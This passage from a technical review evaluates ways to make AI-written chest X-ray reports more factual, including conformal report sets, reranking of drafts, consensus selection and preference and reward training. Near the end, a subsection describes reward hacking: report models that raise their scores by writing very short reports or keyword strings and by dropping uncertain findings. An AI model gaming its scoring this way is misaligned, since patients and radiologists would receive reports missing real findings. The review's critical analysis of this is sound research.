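| Bedi and colleagues | Flag sentences | Summaries with an unflagged unsupported sentence |
| Zhang and colleagues | Flag sentences | Correct sentences with a flag |
| *Conformal Alignment* | Approve reports | Approved reports that do not match the reference |

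### Returning several reports: CLM

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, developed a set method known as CLM. For each X-ray, it builds a set of reports as follows:

1. The report model samples a report.
2. The software discards the report if its probability is too low or if it is too similar to one already in the set. Otherwise it adds the report.
3. If a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, the software stops. If not, it samples again, up to a maximum number.

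This takes three thresholds, so developers cannot simply sort one list of numbers. They try many combinations on held-out cases and accept one only if its results would be unlikely for a combination that breaks the limit. Take a limit of 30% on sets without an acceptable report, and 100 held-out cases. To pass at 95% confidence, a single combination may fail on at most 22 cases, not 30. The resulting guarantee has two parts:

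$$P\bigl(P(\text{at least one acceptable report}) \ge 1-\epsilon\bigr) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here ε is the limit on failures and δ is the chance that an unlucky held-out set led to a bad choice of thresholds. This guarantee protects a hospital better than one that holds only on average over all possible held-out sets, but it requires a safety margin, and sometimes no combination of thresholds passes.

In their radiology test, Quach and colleagues counted a report as acceptable if all 14 CheXbert labels matched the reference. They also selected individual sentences that should each be correct. They counted a sentence as correct if it scored at least 0.4 against a reference sentence on ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. "Small right pleural effusion" scores 0.75 against "Small left pleural effusion", so a sentence that names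 the wrong side would count as correct under the guarantee.

### SCOPE-Gen: fewer checks and smaller sets

Calibrating CLM with radiologists would be expensive, because someone has to judge every sampled report for every held-out case. Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2024), in *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering*, designed SCOPE-Gen to reduce this work. It first samples a set of reports, then removes near-duplicates, then removes low-quality reports. Each step has its own threshold and its own share of the held-out cases. The success rates multiply:

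$$1-\alpha = (1-\alpha_0)(1-\alpha_1)(1-\alpha_2)$$

For a 70% target, each of the three steps could succeed about 89% of the time, since 0.89³ is about 0.70. Sampling succeeds if the set contains an acceptable report, and a filter succeeds if it keeps one. During calibration, the judge can stop at the first acceptable report.

On MIMIC-CXR, with 600 held-out cases and automatic labels, SCOPE-Gen needed 4.2 checks per case (about 2,500 in total), while CLM needed 20 (about 12,000). SCOPE-Gen also returned smaller sets, averaging 7.4 reports compared with CLM's 14.4. Calibration still failed in about 20% of SCOPE-Gen's runs and 24% of CLM's. SCOPE-Gen fails when the report model produces no acceptable report for too many of the held-out cases.

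### Testing the sets with radiologists

The CLARITY study tested both methods against radiologists' judgements of the image. Kontogeorgis and colleagues used SCOPE-Gen's sampling step without its filters. They calibrated on 196 exams with CheXbert labels, then tested on the 97 exams for which radiologists had judged all ten MedGemma-27B reports. Requiring every label to match left too few acceptable reports, so they accepted any report with a CheXbert F1 of at least 0.4. The ranges below cover two versions of each method with different stopping scores.

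| Target | Method | Average reports returned | Exams with an acceptable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | SCOPE-Gen | 4.70 to 5.00 | 67 to 68% |
| 70% | CLM | 9.59 to 9.91 | 75 to 76% |
| 55% | SCOPE-Gen | 2.00 to 2.23 | 53 to 54% |
| 55% | CLM | 8.05 to 10.00 | 67 to 77% |

SCOPE-Gen came close to its targets, and with 97 exams the small shortfalls could be due to chance. CLM reached them only by returning nearly every report available. Neither guarantee covered the radiologists' judgements, because both methods were calibrated with CheXbert labels. Reports that the radiologists judged better did not have higher CheXbert F1 scores, so SCOPE-Gen probably came close because the two standards accept a similar share of exams, not because they accept the same reports.

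A stricter label standard did not solve the problem. When the researchers raised the required F1 to 0.5, CLM could no longer calibrate for the 70% target, and SCOPE-Gen's sets grew to between six and seven reports. At 0.6, neither method could calibrate for that target.

Calibrating on the radiologists' own judgements was also difficult. The researchers randomly split the 97 exams 100 times, using 77 for calibration and 20 for testing. For the 70% target, one version of SCOPE-Gen calibrated every time but returned 8.6 of the ten reports on average. The other version calibrated in only 31 splits, and the two versions of CLM did so in six and three. For the 55% target, both versions of SCOPE-Gen always calibrated and returned about three reports, while CLM still failed in roughly half the splits.

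### Errors cluster by image

The radiologists accepted 39.4% of all the generated reports. If each report had that chance independently of the others, a set of three would contain an acceptable one 78% of the time:

$$1-(1-0.394)^3 = 0.78$$

The actual sets did much worse. One version of SCOPE-Gen returns the same number of reports for every exam, so comparing its results across settings shows how much each extra report helped. The figure for ten reports comes from CLM.

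| Reports per exam | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 63% | 53% |
| 3 | 78% | 60% |
| 5 | 92% | 67% |
| 7 | 97% | 71% |
| 10 | 99% | 77% |

For 23% of the exams (about 22 of 97), none of the ten reports was acceptable. If the errors had been independent, this would have happened in fewer than one exam. In the other 75 exams, about half the reports were acceptable. Some X-rays are therefore much harder for this model than others, and it can repeat the same mistake when more reports are sampled.

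This also explains why calibration so often failed. With ten reports per exam, no method could exceed 77% on these cases, so a 70% target left little room for CLM's safety margin. A 90% target would be impossible without a better report model or many more samples, and judging by the table, extra samples add less and less.

### What a radiologist would do with five reports

On average, two of SCOPE-Gen's five reports would be acceptable. In about a third of exams none would be, and nothing in the set would identify those exams or show which report to trust. A radiologist would have to read the X-ray as carefully as before and then check five drafts against it. Writing a new report might be faster. Kontogeorgis and colleagues did not measure how long this process would take or whether the final reports would be better.

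Software could reduce the reading by showing one draft and marking the findings on which the others disagree. If two of the five mention an effusion, the radiologist would know to look for one. Like RadFlag, this would miss any error that all the reports share. Software could also pick one report from the set, but the 70% guarantee would not apply to that report, because it guarantees only that the set contains an acceptable one.

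### When the hospital's cases differ

The guarantee can fail if new cases differ from the held-out ones. At the hospital in the earlier example, filtered reports were wrong for 5% of normal X-rays and 30% of abnormal ones. If it used the same threshold in an intensive care unit where 80% of X-rays are abnormal, the error rate would rise from 10% to 25%. A new version of the report model could also break the guarantee, because its claims and scores might follow a different pattern.

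Chen and colleagues measured this kind of failure in biographies, maths problems and general questions. When the calibration claims came from a different language model, accuracy could fall below the target, most clearly on the maths problems. Accuracy also dropped when the researchers replaced some correct claims in the test outputs with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data restored accuracy to the target but left many more outputs empty.

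Bedi and colleagues also found that thresholds set on one type of document were less reliable on another, and they advise recalibrating in each new setting. Li and colleagues suggest updating the held-out cases regularly, giving older ones less weight, and adding a check for unusual inputs. All of this requires new labels, which for radiology reports take radiologists' time.

A hospital would not notice the problem from the filtered reports alone, because the software cannot identify which remaining claims are wrong. The hospital could have radiologists check a random sample of reports against the images. If the true error rate were 10%, a sample of 100 would contain 16 or more wrong reports only about 4% of the time, so finding that many would be a good reason to stop using the threshold and recalibrate.

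## Choosing the most factual of several candidate reports

Reranking software generates several candidate reports, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score, so the radiologist reads one draft instead of the several in a conformal set. In the CLARITY study, always choosing an acceptable report when there was one would have raised the share of acceptable drafts from 39% to 77% without changing the model. But the software has no reference report to check the candidates against, so it needs another way to judge which one is right.

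### The most probable candidate is often not the best

In *FactReranker*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured how much a model can lose by returning its most probable text. The language model BART summarised the findings section of each MIMIC-CXR report as an impression. It did not receive the X-ray, so the experiment does not measure errors in reading images. For each of 1,606 test reports, beam search kept ten candidate impressions. Normally it would return the most probable one.

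Those most probable impressions scored 45.97 out of 100 on a version of the RadGraph score. When the researchers instead picked whichever of the ten candidates agreed best with the radiologist's own impression, the score rose to 64.35. No hospital could use this method, called an oracle, because it needs the radiologist's impression in order to choose, but it shows how much better selection could raise the score. The way the software generates candidates also matters, since the best of ten randomly sampled impressions scored only 49.62.

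Part of this gap is only a matter of wording. The paper lists ten candidates for a patient whose radiologist wrote "No evidence of acute cardiopulmonary process". Five of them are:

| Candidate | Rank by probability | RadGraph score |
|---|---|---|
| Unremarkable chest radiographic examination | 1 | 0 |
| No evidence of acute cardiopulmonary process | 2 | 100 |
| No evidence of acute intrathoracic process | 3 | 67 |
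| No acute cardiopulmonary process | 4 | 100 |
| Normal chest radiographic examination | 6 | 0 |

Beam search would return the report in the top row and score 0, while the oracle would score 100. A doctor would probably conclude from either report that the X-ray shows nothing urgent, so the 18-point gap overstates how much more factual the best candidates are.

### Predicting the facts that the summary should contain

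Xie and colleagues replaced the oracle with a reranker that works in two steps:

1. RadGraph turns the findings section into a list of facts. Each fact is a labelled term, with a note of whether it has a relation to another term. A further trained copy of BART converts this list into the facts that the impression should contain.
2. RadGraph extracts the facts from each candidate, and the software picks the candidate that overlaps most with the prediction:

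$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared facts}}{\text{facts in the candidate} + \text{predicted facts}}$$

For the patient above, a correct prediction would contain three facts: "acute" (absent), "cardiopulmonary" (anatomy) and "process" (absent). "No evidence of acute intrathoracic process" also has three facts and shares two of them, so its score is 4/6, or 0.67.

The chosen impressions scored 53.17, which closed 39% of the gap between 45.97 and 64.35. Another table in the paper gives 44.3 for beam search, 53.2 for the reranker and 60.1 for the oracle. By those figures, the reranker closed 56% of the gap. The paper does not explain the difference.

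The gain depends on the prediction. When the researchers compared candidates with the facts in the findings section itself, the score fell to 38.2, below the beam search score, because findings contain many facts that an impression leaves out. When they used BART without the extra training, it produced broken lists of facts and the score was 45.0.

Using RadGraph both to select the impressions and to score them favours the method, but CheXbert F1 also rose from 71.00 to 76.36, so the improvement is not limited to RadGraph scores. A bigger limitation for AI-written reports is that reranking assumes the findings section is correct. If a model had hallucinated a nodule there, the reranker could rank an impression that repeats the error above one that omits it.

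### Choosing among 128 drafts with a verifier

Thomas and colleagues tested selection on reports written from images. MAIRA-2 generated 128 drafts of the findings section per exam at a temperature of 1.0, and the Stanford verifier, which takes only text as input, estimated the probability that each sentence was correct. Plain selection returns the draft with the highest average probability across its sentences.

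Choosing the draft with the highest average sentence score favors drafts that leave out doubtful findings. Suppose a patient has a small left effusion, and the verifier scores "small left pleural effusion" at 0.5, "no pneumothorax" at 0.9 and "heart size is normal" at 0.7. A draft with all three sentences averages 0.7. A draft without the effusion averages 0.8 and is chosen, although it omits the only abnormal finding.

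The real scores suggest that this could happen often. In the paper's five printed examples, nine sentences report an abnormality or surgical material, and the verifier gave eight of them 0.22 or less. A sentence about an enlarged heart got 0.146, and one about congested vessels got 0.049. Some of these low scores were right, because the reference reports did not support the findings. The ninth sentence, about healed rib fractures, was correct and got 0.916, so the verifier does not reject every abnormal finding. But choosing the report with the highest average score will tend to favour short lists of normal findings.

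Weighted selection partly counteracts this by letting the drafts vote:

1. CheXbert labels every draft, and the software groups drafts whose 14 labels are identical.
2. The software adds up the verifier's scores within each group.
3. It picks the group with the highest total, then returns the highest-scoring draft in that group.

Take five candidates, three that report an effusion and two that call everything normal:

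| Group | Verifier scores | Sum | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Normal | 0.9, 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

Plain selection returns the normal draft with 0.9. Weighted selection returns one of the two effusion drafts with 0.6, because 1.7 is more than 1.6.

The sum equals the number of drafts in a group times their average score, so with 128 candidates the size of the group can easily decide the result. Sixty drafts averaging 0.55 total 33 and beat forty averaging 0.8, which total 32. If most drafts report a real effusion, their number offsets the verifier's tendency to score normal sentences higher. If only a minority do, either rule will usually leave the effusion out.

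CheXbert ignores the side of the body, so drafts with a left effusion and drafts with a right one can fall into the same group and count as support for each other. The choice of side then depends on the verifier. If the two drafts scoring 0.6 in the example disagreed about the side, the rule would have no basis for choosing between them.

### Which baseline the 7.4% gain uses

The abstract reports a relative gain of 7.4% in CheXbert F1 from weighted selection, but the paper does not say what it is relative to. Neither of the comparison figures it prints gives that number:

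| Reports | CheXbert F1 | Relative gain of weighted selection |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted selection from 128 drafts | 0.3575 | |
| Plain selection from 128 drafts | 0.3077 | 16.2% |
| Unselected reports in a separate test | 0.3293 | 8.6% |
| Baseline that a 7.4% gain implies | about 0.333 | 7.4% |

The same abstract reports a 0.6% gain in BERTScore, which implies a baseline of about 0.854. Plain selection reached 0.8584, so it cannot be that baseline either. A natural baseline would be a single random draft or MAIRA-2's most probable draft, but this is a guess.

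Plain selection scored lower than the unselected reports (0.308 against 0.329), so a hospital could generate 128 drafts per exam, apply the plain rule and get a lower score than the model's ordinary output. This does not prove that the verifier performed badly, because the drafts were sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and may be worse on average than the unselected reports, which MAIRA-2 generated with its default settings. A fair test of the verifier would compare the chosen draft with a random one from the same 128.

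### Discarding the worst drafts

The verifier can also reject drafts instead of choosing among them. Thomas and colleagues took one MAIRA-2 report per exam, ranked the reports by average sentence score, and discarded those with the lowest scores. They repeated this with ReXTrust, the classifier that uses hidden states, and with the entropy of MAIRA-2's own token probabilities.

| Share discarded | Verifier: CheXbert F1 | ReXTrust: CheXbert F1 | Entropy: CheXbert F1 | Verifier: RadGraph F1 | Entropy: RadGraph F1 |
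|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.329 | 0.329 | 0.329 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 10% | 0.344 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.224 | 0.223 |
| 20% | 0.358 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.225 | 0.226 |

Discarding the worst 10% raised CheXbert F1 by 4.5%. This is cleaner evidence for the verifier than the weighted selection result, because the ranking did not use CheXbert. RadGraph F1 hardly improved, and entropy did slightly better on that metric when 20% were discarded.

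Discarding 20% of single drafts raised CheXbert F1 as much as weighted selection from 128 drafts did, and it required far less computing. But discarding drafts doesn't change the remaining reports. The average rises because the system leaves a fifth of the patients without a draft, and a radiologist would have to write their reports from scratch. The remaining exams may also be easier.

### Choosing the draft that agrees most with the others

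Consensus selection needs no verifier. The software compares each of *N* candidates with all the others and returns the one with the highest average similarity:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \text{similarity}(\text{report}_i, \text{report}_j)$$

*CCS* measures similarity with an embedding model, which turns each report into a list of numbers so that reports with similar content end up close together. The researchers adapted it on pairs of X-rays and reports and call its similarity score "image-grounded", but when it compares candidates it receives only their text. On MIMIC-CXR, they sampled eight reports per image and calculated CheXbert F1 over 14 labels:

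| Choice of report | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no selection | 0.411 |
| Random choice from the eight | 0.446 |
| Highest average token probability | 0.461 |
| Consensus with the embedding model | 0.471 |

The consensus method gained 0.025 over a random choice from the same drafts, a control that the Stanford comparison lacks. It also improved CheXbert F1 for three other report generators on three datasets. Choosing by token probability gained 0.015, so the model's probabilities help somewhat, though they often fail to identify the best candidate.

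### Choosing and grading with the same score

A selection rule can score well because the same program chooses the reports and grades them. Weighted selection has this problem, since it groups drafts by CheXbert labels and its main result is measured in CheXbert F1. It improved on plain selection by 16.2% on CheXbert F1 but by about 0.1% on BERTScore.

Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampled Evidence to Radiology Reports*, tested how the similarity score used for consensus affects the quality of the chosen report. They sampled 32 reports per image from each of 13 report generators, then changed only the similarity score used to choose among them. On MIMIC-CXR, choosing by RadGraph instead of CheXbert lowered CheXbert F1 by an average of 0.022 and raised RadGraph F1 by an average of 0.043, and CheXbert F1 fell and RadGraph F1 rose for all 13 generators. GREEN, the score that agreed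 best with radiologists in the CLARITY study, was also slightly higher when reports were chosen by RadGraph (by 0.007 on average, and for 11 of the 13 generators).

*CCS* found the same pattern for most scores, but choosing by agreement on the 14 CheXbert labels gave a CheXbert F1 of 0.446, no better than a random choice. Grading with the same program therefore doesn't guarantee a good result, and some of the gain from weighted selection may be real. CheXbert F1 can't show how much, because it had no clear link with radiologists' judgements. Label-based and text-based scores also tended to pick different reports, with agreement only slightly better than chance.

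A label score can miss errors and omissions. In one example that *CCS* presents as a success, the chosen report has a perfect CheXbert F1 of 1.0. The reference report describes a mildly enlarged heart and a rounded opacity at the base of the right lung, for which the radiologist could not rule out an abscess. The chosen report calls the heart "moderately enlarged", leaves out the opacity and states that a catheter is "unchanged in position", although the model had received only one image.

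### Why agreement favours normal reports

Most reports rule out the same common diseases, so candidates agree easily on normal findings. *CCS* warns that consensus on labels may therefore favour cautious reports that mention few abnormalities, which it calls a silence bias.

Zhao and colleagues found an extreme case on IU-Xray, where most exams are normal. They tested several selection rules on reports from the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they had trained on IU-Xray. The five findings in the table are atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion.

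| Choice of report | F1 for five findings, pooled | GREEN | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.073 | 0.573 | 0.312 |
| Consensus by shared words | 0 | 0.599 | 0.396 |
| Consensus by embedding | 0 | 0.602 | 0.374 |
| Closest to training reports | 0.040 | 0.626 | 0.354 |

An F1 of 0 means the reports chosen by consensus did not correctly identify any case of the five findings in 446 test images. Yet GREEN and RadGraph F1 both improved. Both scores rise when normal findings match, so a rule that nearly always returns a normal report can score well on a mostly normal dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, where disease is more common, consensus by embedding raised the same model's F1 for the five findings from 0.573 to 0.606.

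The problem also depends on the report model. In *CCS*, consensus selection improved this F1 on IU-Xray for three models, including Libra, which rose from 0.410 to 0.458. Their developers had trained them on other data, so the models had not adapted to IU-Xray's high share of normal cases.

The rule in the table's last row comes from Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026), in *SDR*. It splits a candidate report into sentences, turns each sentence into an embedding and measures how close the set of embeddings is to those of real training reports. The score doesn't depend on the patient, so a given text gets the same score whether or not the X-ray shows a pneumothorax. The rule can filter out bizarre drafts, but it can't be used to determine which of two typical drafts is true.

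Gulluk and colleagues report gains over a random choice for general-purpose models. With one prompt, the RadGraph F1 of GPT-4o mini rose from 0.167 to 0.216. These are the best results from many combinations of distance measures and settings, so they are probably too high. The score of a model the researchers had already trained with one of these distances stayed at 0.282, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from making a general model's text sound like a radiology report. On MIMIC-CXR, Zhao and colleagues found that the rule gave a GREEN score of 0.469, compared with 0.487 for greedy decoding.

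Real findings often appear in only a minority of drafts. Zhao and colleagues counted how many of the 32 MIMIC-CXR drafts mentioned each finding, then varied the number of mentions required to accept it. For one version of Qwen2.5-VL, the results were:

| Mentions required | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 17 of 32 (a majority) | 53% | 33% |
| 3 of 32 | 33% | 59% |

A majority vote missed two thirds of the findings in the reference reports. Accepting any finding mentioned at least three times recovered many of them, but two thirds of the accepted findings were wrong. A hospital could use the lower threshold to show a radiologist where to look, but not to write the report.

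### When every candidate shares the error

Selection can only return a report that the model has generated. Across the 13 generators that Zhao and colleagues tested, an average of 36% of MIMIC-CXR images had no candidate whose CheXbert labels all matched the reference, even with 32 attempts.

If all 128 drafts contain the same false "no pneumothorax", no selection rule can avoid it. The chosen draft may then look more trustworthy than an ordinary one because it passed a check, even though that check could not have caught the error. Software can avoid comparisons with unseen exams by discarding every candidate that contains "unchanged", but only if at least one candidate does not contain the word.

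Choosing the wrong candidate is as common a problem as having no good one to choose. Zhao and colleagues chose candidates with a score that also used information from the image, but for 51% of MIMIC-CXR images and 47% of IU-Xray images, another candidate had fewer label errors, a problem that generating more candidates would not fix.

Software can also decide on each finding separately, then have a second model write a new report from those decisions. The new report can contain a combination of findings that no single draft had. On MIMIC-CXR, one version raised average CheXbert F1 from 0.353 with greedy decoding to 0.494, but GREEN fell slightly, from 0.487 to 0.481. The writing step also removed 488 false findings and 215 correct ones, so a report produced this way needs another check.

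### Cost and the missing test with radiologists

Generating 128 drafts of 100 tokens each means writing 12,800 tokens for one report. Thomas and colleagues used eight H100 data-centre processors for their selection experiments. The verifier is small, so most of the computation goes into generating drafts that are then discarded. Consensus selection also compares every pair of drafts, which means 28 comparisons for eight drafts and 8,128 for 128. This is manageable with embeddings but takes a lot of computation if a large language model has to judge each pair. In *CCS*, the gains tapered off as the number of drafts rose from 2 to 16, and the researchers settled on eight.

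Stopping weak drafts early reduces computation. In the method of Gulluk and colleagues, each candidate starts as a single sentence. The software then drops the lower-scoring half before each further sentence, until one draft remains. Across four commercial models, this would have saved 42 to 60% of the tokens. For GPT-4o mini, CheXbert F1 was 0.688 with a random choice, 0.702 with early stopping and 0.714 when the software scored complete drafts. However, the software may drop a draft that begins with routine text before the draft reaches the important finding.

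None of these studies shows that radiologists prefer the chosen reports. *CCS* had no radiologists assess its results, and Zhao and colleagues caution that automatic scores do not replace expert assessment. Thomas and colleagues and Xie and colleagues also relied on automatic scores.

Researchers could test selection rules directly on the CLARITY data, because radiologists have already judged all ten reports for each exam. They could apply each rule and count how often it picks an acceptable report. A rule that succeeded for 58% of exams would close half the gap between random and perfect selection. With only 97 exams, the test could detect a gain of that size but not a difference of a few percentage points between two rules.

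## Training and decoding methods that make factual reports more likely

With reranking, the model writes many drafts for every patient and the software discards all but one. Developers can instead try to make the first draft more factual by training the model further or giving it extra information while it writes.

### Likelihood calibration

Ordinary training raises the probability of the radiologist's report but never compares a good draft with a bad one. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, added a training stage called SLiC that makes this comparison:

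1. The trained model writes several candidates for each case in its own training set.
2. The software scores each candidate by its similarity to the reference.
3. The software takes pairs of candidates and trains the model to give the better one a higher probability.

The version that worked best uses a rank loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; b - \log P(\text{better}) + \log P(\text{worse})\bigr)$$

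Here *P*(better) and *P*(worse) are the probabilities of the two complete texts, and *b* is the required gap between their logarithms. With *b* = 1, the better text must be about 2.7 times as probable as the worse one. Once the gap reaches *b*, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect.

Take two candidate reports that differ only in the side of an effusion, when the effusion is on the left. If the rest of the text has the same probability in both, only the probabilities of "left" and "right" matter:

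| Stage of training | "left" | "right" | Log gap | Loss with *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.69 | 1.69 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| End | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 0 |

Greedy decoding would choose the wrong side at the start of training but chooses the correct one by the end, so the hospital needs only one draft. This works on new patients only if the encoder's output shows which side the fluid is on. Otherwise, the model can only memorise the sides in its training cases.

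The loss depends only on the gap, so the model could reduce it by making both texts improbable. SLiC therefore adds a second loss that keeps the model close to its earlier predictions. This raised the average gain slightly, from about 3.5% to 4.1%.

These gains are in ROUGE scores for summaries of news articles, Reddit posts and chats. ROUGE measures word overlap, so the gains do not show that the summaries became more factual. For radiology, developers would have to rank the candidates with a factual score, and training would not correct any error that the score missed. CheXbert labels, for example, would rate the two effusion reports as equal, so the model would learn nothing from that pair.

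*Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (Adams, 2024) applies contrastive tuning to clinical text. The training sets paired more faithful summaries with less faithful ones, as judged by automatic scores. In one example, three versions of a model wrote an abstract, and an annotator rated the one from the version tuned for faithfulness the least relevant. One example cannot establish a trade-off between faithfulness and relevance. However, Adams also found that sentences became less faithful as summaries grew longer, so a model could improve its score by writing less. When experts annotated automatic hospital summaries, they found incorrect claims and critical omissions that the existing scores had missed.

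Both of these studies used text as input, so they are only indirect evidence for reports written from images. *SAT-RRG* (Liu, Li and colleagues) applies a related idea to radiology reports. A separate language model identifies where the generated report differs in meaning from the reference, and training then lowers the probability of the wrong tokens at those points.

### Preference training against comparisons with earlier exams

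Direct preference optimization (DPO) also trains a model on pairs of better and worse texts, and Banerjee and colleagues tested it on chest X-ray reports. The rejected text in each pair was a radiologist's report that mentioned earlier exams. The preferred text was the same report after GPT-4 had removed most of these mentions. With 19,806 such pairs, the researchers minimised

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P(\text{preferred})}{P_0(\text{preferred})} - \log\frac{P(\text{rejected})}{P_0(\text{rejected})}\right]\right)$$

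where $P_0$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model, β is a scaling factor and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred report gains probability relative to the rejected one.

Most lines in a rejected report are correct, but standard DPO penalises them along with the comparisons to earlier exams. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also tried giving less weight to lines that did not mention an earlier exam. A weight of 1 is equivalent to standard DPO, and a weight of 0 ignores those lines.

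| Training | Lines mentioning an earlier exam, per report | RadGraph F1 | Reports with a major error, according to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.34 | 0.192 | 64% |
| Ordinary training on the edited reports | 1.28 | 0.252 | 61% |
| DPO, weight 1 | 0.42 | 0.193 | 64% |
| DPO, weight 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.176 | 85% |
| DPO, weight 0 | 0.39 | 0.195 | 70% |

For the last column, a radiologist or trainee radiologist checked reports for 33 studies against the reference without knowing which model had written them. The version with the fewest comparisons had a major error in 28 of the 33 reports, and the original model had one in 21. With so few studies, this difference could be chance, but it is a reason not to judge a model only by the error it was trained to avoid. Standard DPO removed about two thirds of the comparisons and left the rate of major errors unchanged.

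Banerjee and colleagues conclude that cleaner training data is not enough, because ordinary training on the edited reports hardly reduced comparisons with earlier exams. But by their count of telltale terms, the edited reports still contained about 1.2 lines each that mentioned an earlier exam, close to the 1.28 per report that the model then produced. In the earlier experiment, which deleted such sentences more thoroughly, ordinary training almost eliminated these comparisons.

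### Rewards for factual reports

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reports and a program gives each one a reward, whereas preference training needs ready-made pairs of texts. In 2020, Miura and colleagues rewarded reports whose clinical terms matched the reference report without contradicting it. In 2022, Delbrouck and colleagues used RadGraph for the reward.

Many recent systems use GRPO, the algorithm with which Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained ConRad's confidence scores. The model writes a group of reports for the same image, and each gets an advantage:

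$$A = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{average reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

Training makes reports with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If four reports receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If all four receive zero, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that image.

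#### OraPO: a higher F1 with more false findings

In *OraPO*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a small general-purpose model with three billion parameters, and about 30% of the groups of attempts earned no reward in the first 50 training steps. When this happens, OraPO gives more weight to DPO, with the radiologist's report as the preferred text and the model's failed attempts as the rejected ones.

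GPT-4.1 splits each report into single facts, and a language model checks which of 14 labels the facts support. The reward is a version of F1 that compares these labels with the correct ones and can give extra weight to recall.

OraPO learned from only 1,000 studies, while MambaXray-L, the best earlier model on CheXpert Plus, used 1.27 million training samples. The table compares the two:

| Test | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
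|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert Plus, automatic labels | OraPO | 0.237 | 0.832 | 0.341 |
| | MambaXray-L | 0.377 | 0.319 | 0.335 |
| CheXpert, labels by three radiologists | OraPO | 0.234 | 0.641 | 0.288 |
| | MambaXray-L | 0.395 | 0.326 | 0.280 |
| MIMIC-CXR, all findings pooled | OraPO | 0.342 | 0.811 | 0.481 |
| | MambaXray-L | 0.561 | 0.460 | 0.505 |

OraPO had a slightly higher F1 in the first two tests because it reported far more findings, though many were false. In the pooled results, for every 100 findings in the reference reports, OraPO included 81 and added about 156 false ones, while MambaXray-L included 46 and added about 36 false ones.

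Chen and colleagues defend this trade-off by arguing that a missed disease is usually worse than an extra check. That may be right for a tool that radiologists use to decide where to look. But in a draft report, the trade-off means that about two thirds of the positive labels are wrong, and the radiologist has to find and delete them.

#### A reward for agreeing with itself

In *Aligning Findings with Diagnosis* (January 2026), Zhao, Dai and colleagues trained a model to write the findings and then a list of 14 disease labels. The training reward has five parts: agreement between the findings and the list, accuracy of the findings against the reference labels, accuracy of the list against the same labels, similarity to the radiologist's wording, and correct formatting. The paper reports that this model had better label scores on MIMIC-CXR and fewer hallucinations than models with ordinary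 training.

For each label, a correct positive earns 2 points, a correct negative earns 1, and an error loses 0.3. If a finding has probability *p* of being present, the average reward is

$$\text{reporting it: } 2p - 0.3(1-p) \qquad \text{ruling it out: } (1-p) - 0.3p$$

Reporting the finding scores higher on average than ruling it out whenever *p* is above 0.36. At *p* = 0.40, for example, reporting it scores an average of 0.62 and ruling it out scores 0.48, even though 60% of such patients don't have the finding.

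The agreement reward uses the same points but compares the findings only with the model's own list. A report that lists every disease as present can therefore receive twice as much for agreement as one that consistently rules them all out. If the agreement reward and the two accuracy rewards had equal weight, reporting a finding would increase the expected reward once its probability reached 22%. The reward for wording may reduce this incentive to over-report, but agreement with the model's own list is not evidence that a report matches the image.

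*RadHiera* (2025) uses a simpler rule with a similar weakness. It gives a report 1 point if every positive label in the impression also appears in the findings. A report therefore gets the point even if it invents a pneumothorax in both sections, or if its impression has no positive labels.

### How a reward can rise without better reports

A model can also raise its reward by exploiting the scoring program, which is called reward hacking. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training with RadGraph F1 as the reward improved only that score and produced very short reports. Training with rewards based on RadCliQ, BERTScore or a word-overlap score improved all the measures.

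An invented example shows why omitting text can pay. A reference report contains ten clinical terms. One draft also has ten, of which five match. A second draft leaves out five uncertain terms, one of which was correct:

| Draft | Terms | Matches | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Shortened | 5 | 4 | 0.53 |

The shortened draft earns more even if the correct term it lost was the patient's only abnormal finding.

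*REVA-PO* (2026) shows that a string of common medical keywords, with little grammar or meaning, can get a higher RadGraph F1 than a readable report. GREEN scores tend to be higher for longer reports, because extra normal findings that match the reference raise the score, as in the worked case.

Combining rewards makes some of these tricks harder. In *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), a reward based only on label F1 gave an F1 of 0.514, but the wording was so unlike the radiologists' that BLEU-4 was only 0.046. Adding a reward for wording from the start raised BLEU-4 to 0.081 and lowered F1 to 0.510. Adding it only in a second phase gave a BLEU-4 of 0.097 and an F1 of 0.516. The 0.004 drop in F1 is too small to establish the conflict between accuracy and style that the paper describes.

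Reward training can still improve several scores at once. In *CARE-X* (2026), a model trained with rewards consistently outperformed a version of the same model with only ordinary training at writing reports, answering questions and locating findings. But even when automatic scores improve broadly, the reports still need to be checked against the images.

### Changing the token scores during decoding

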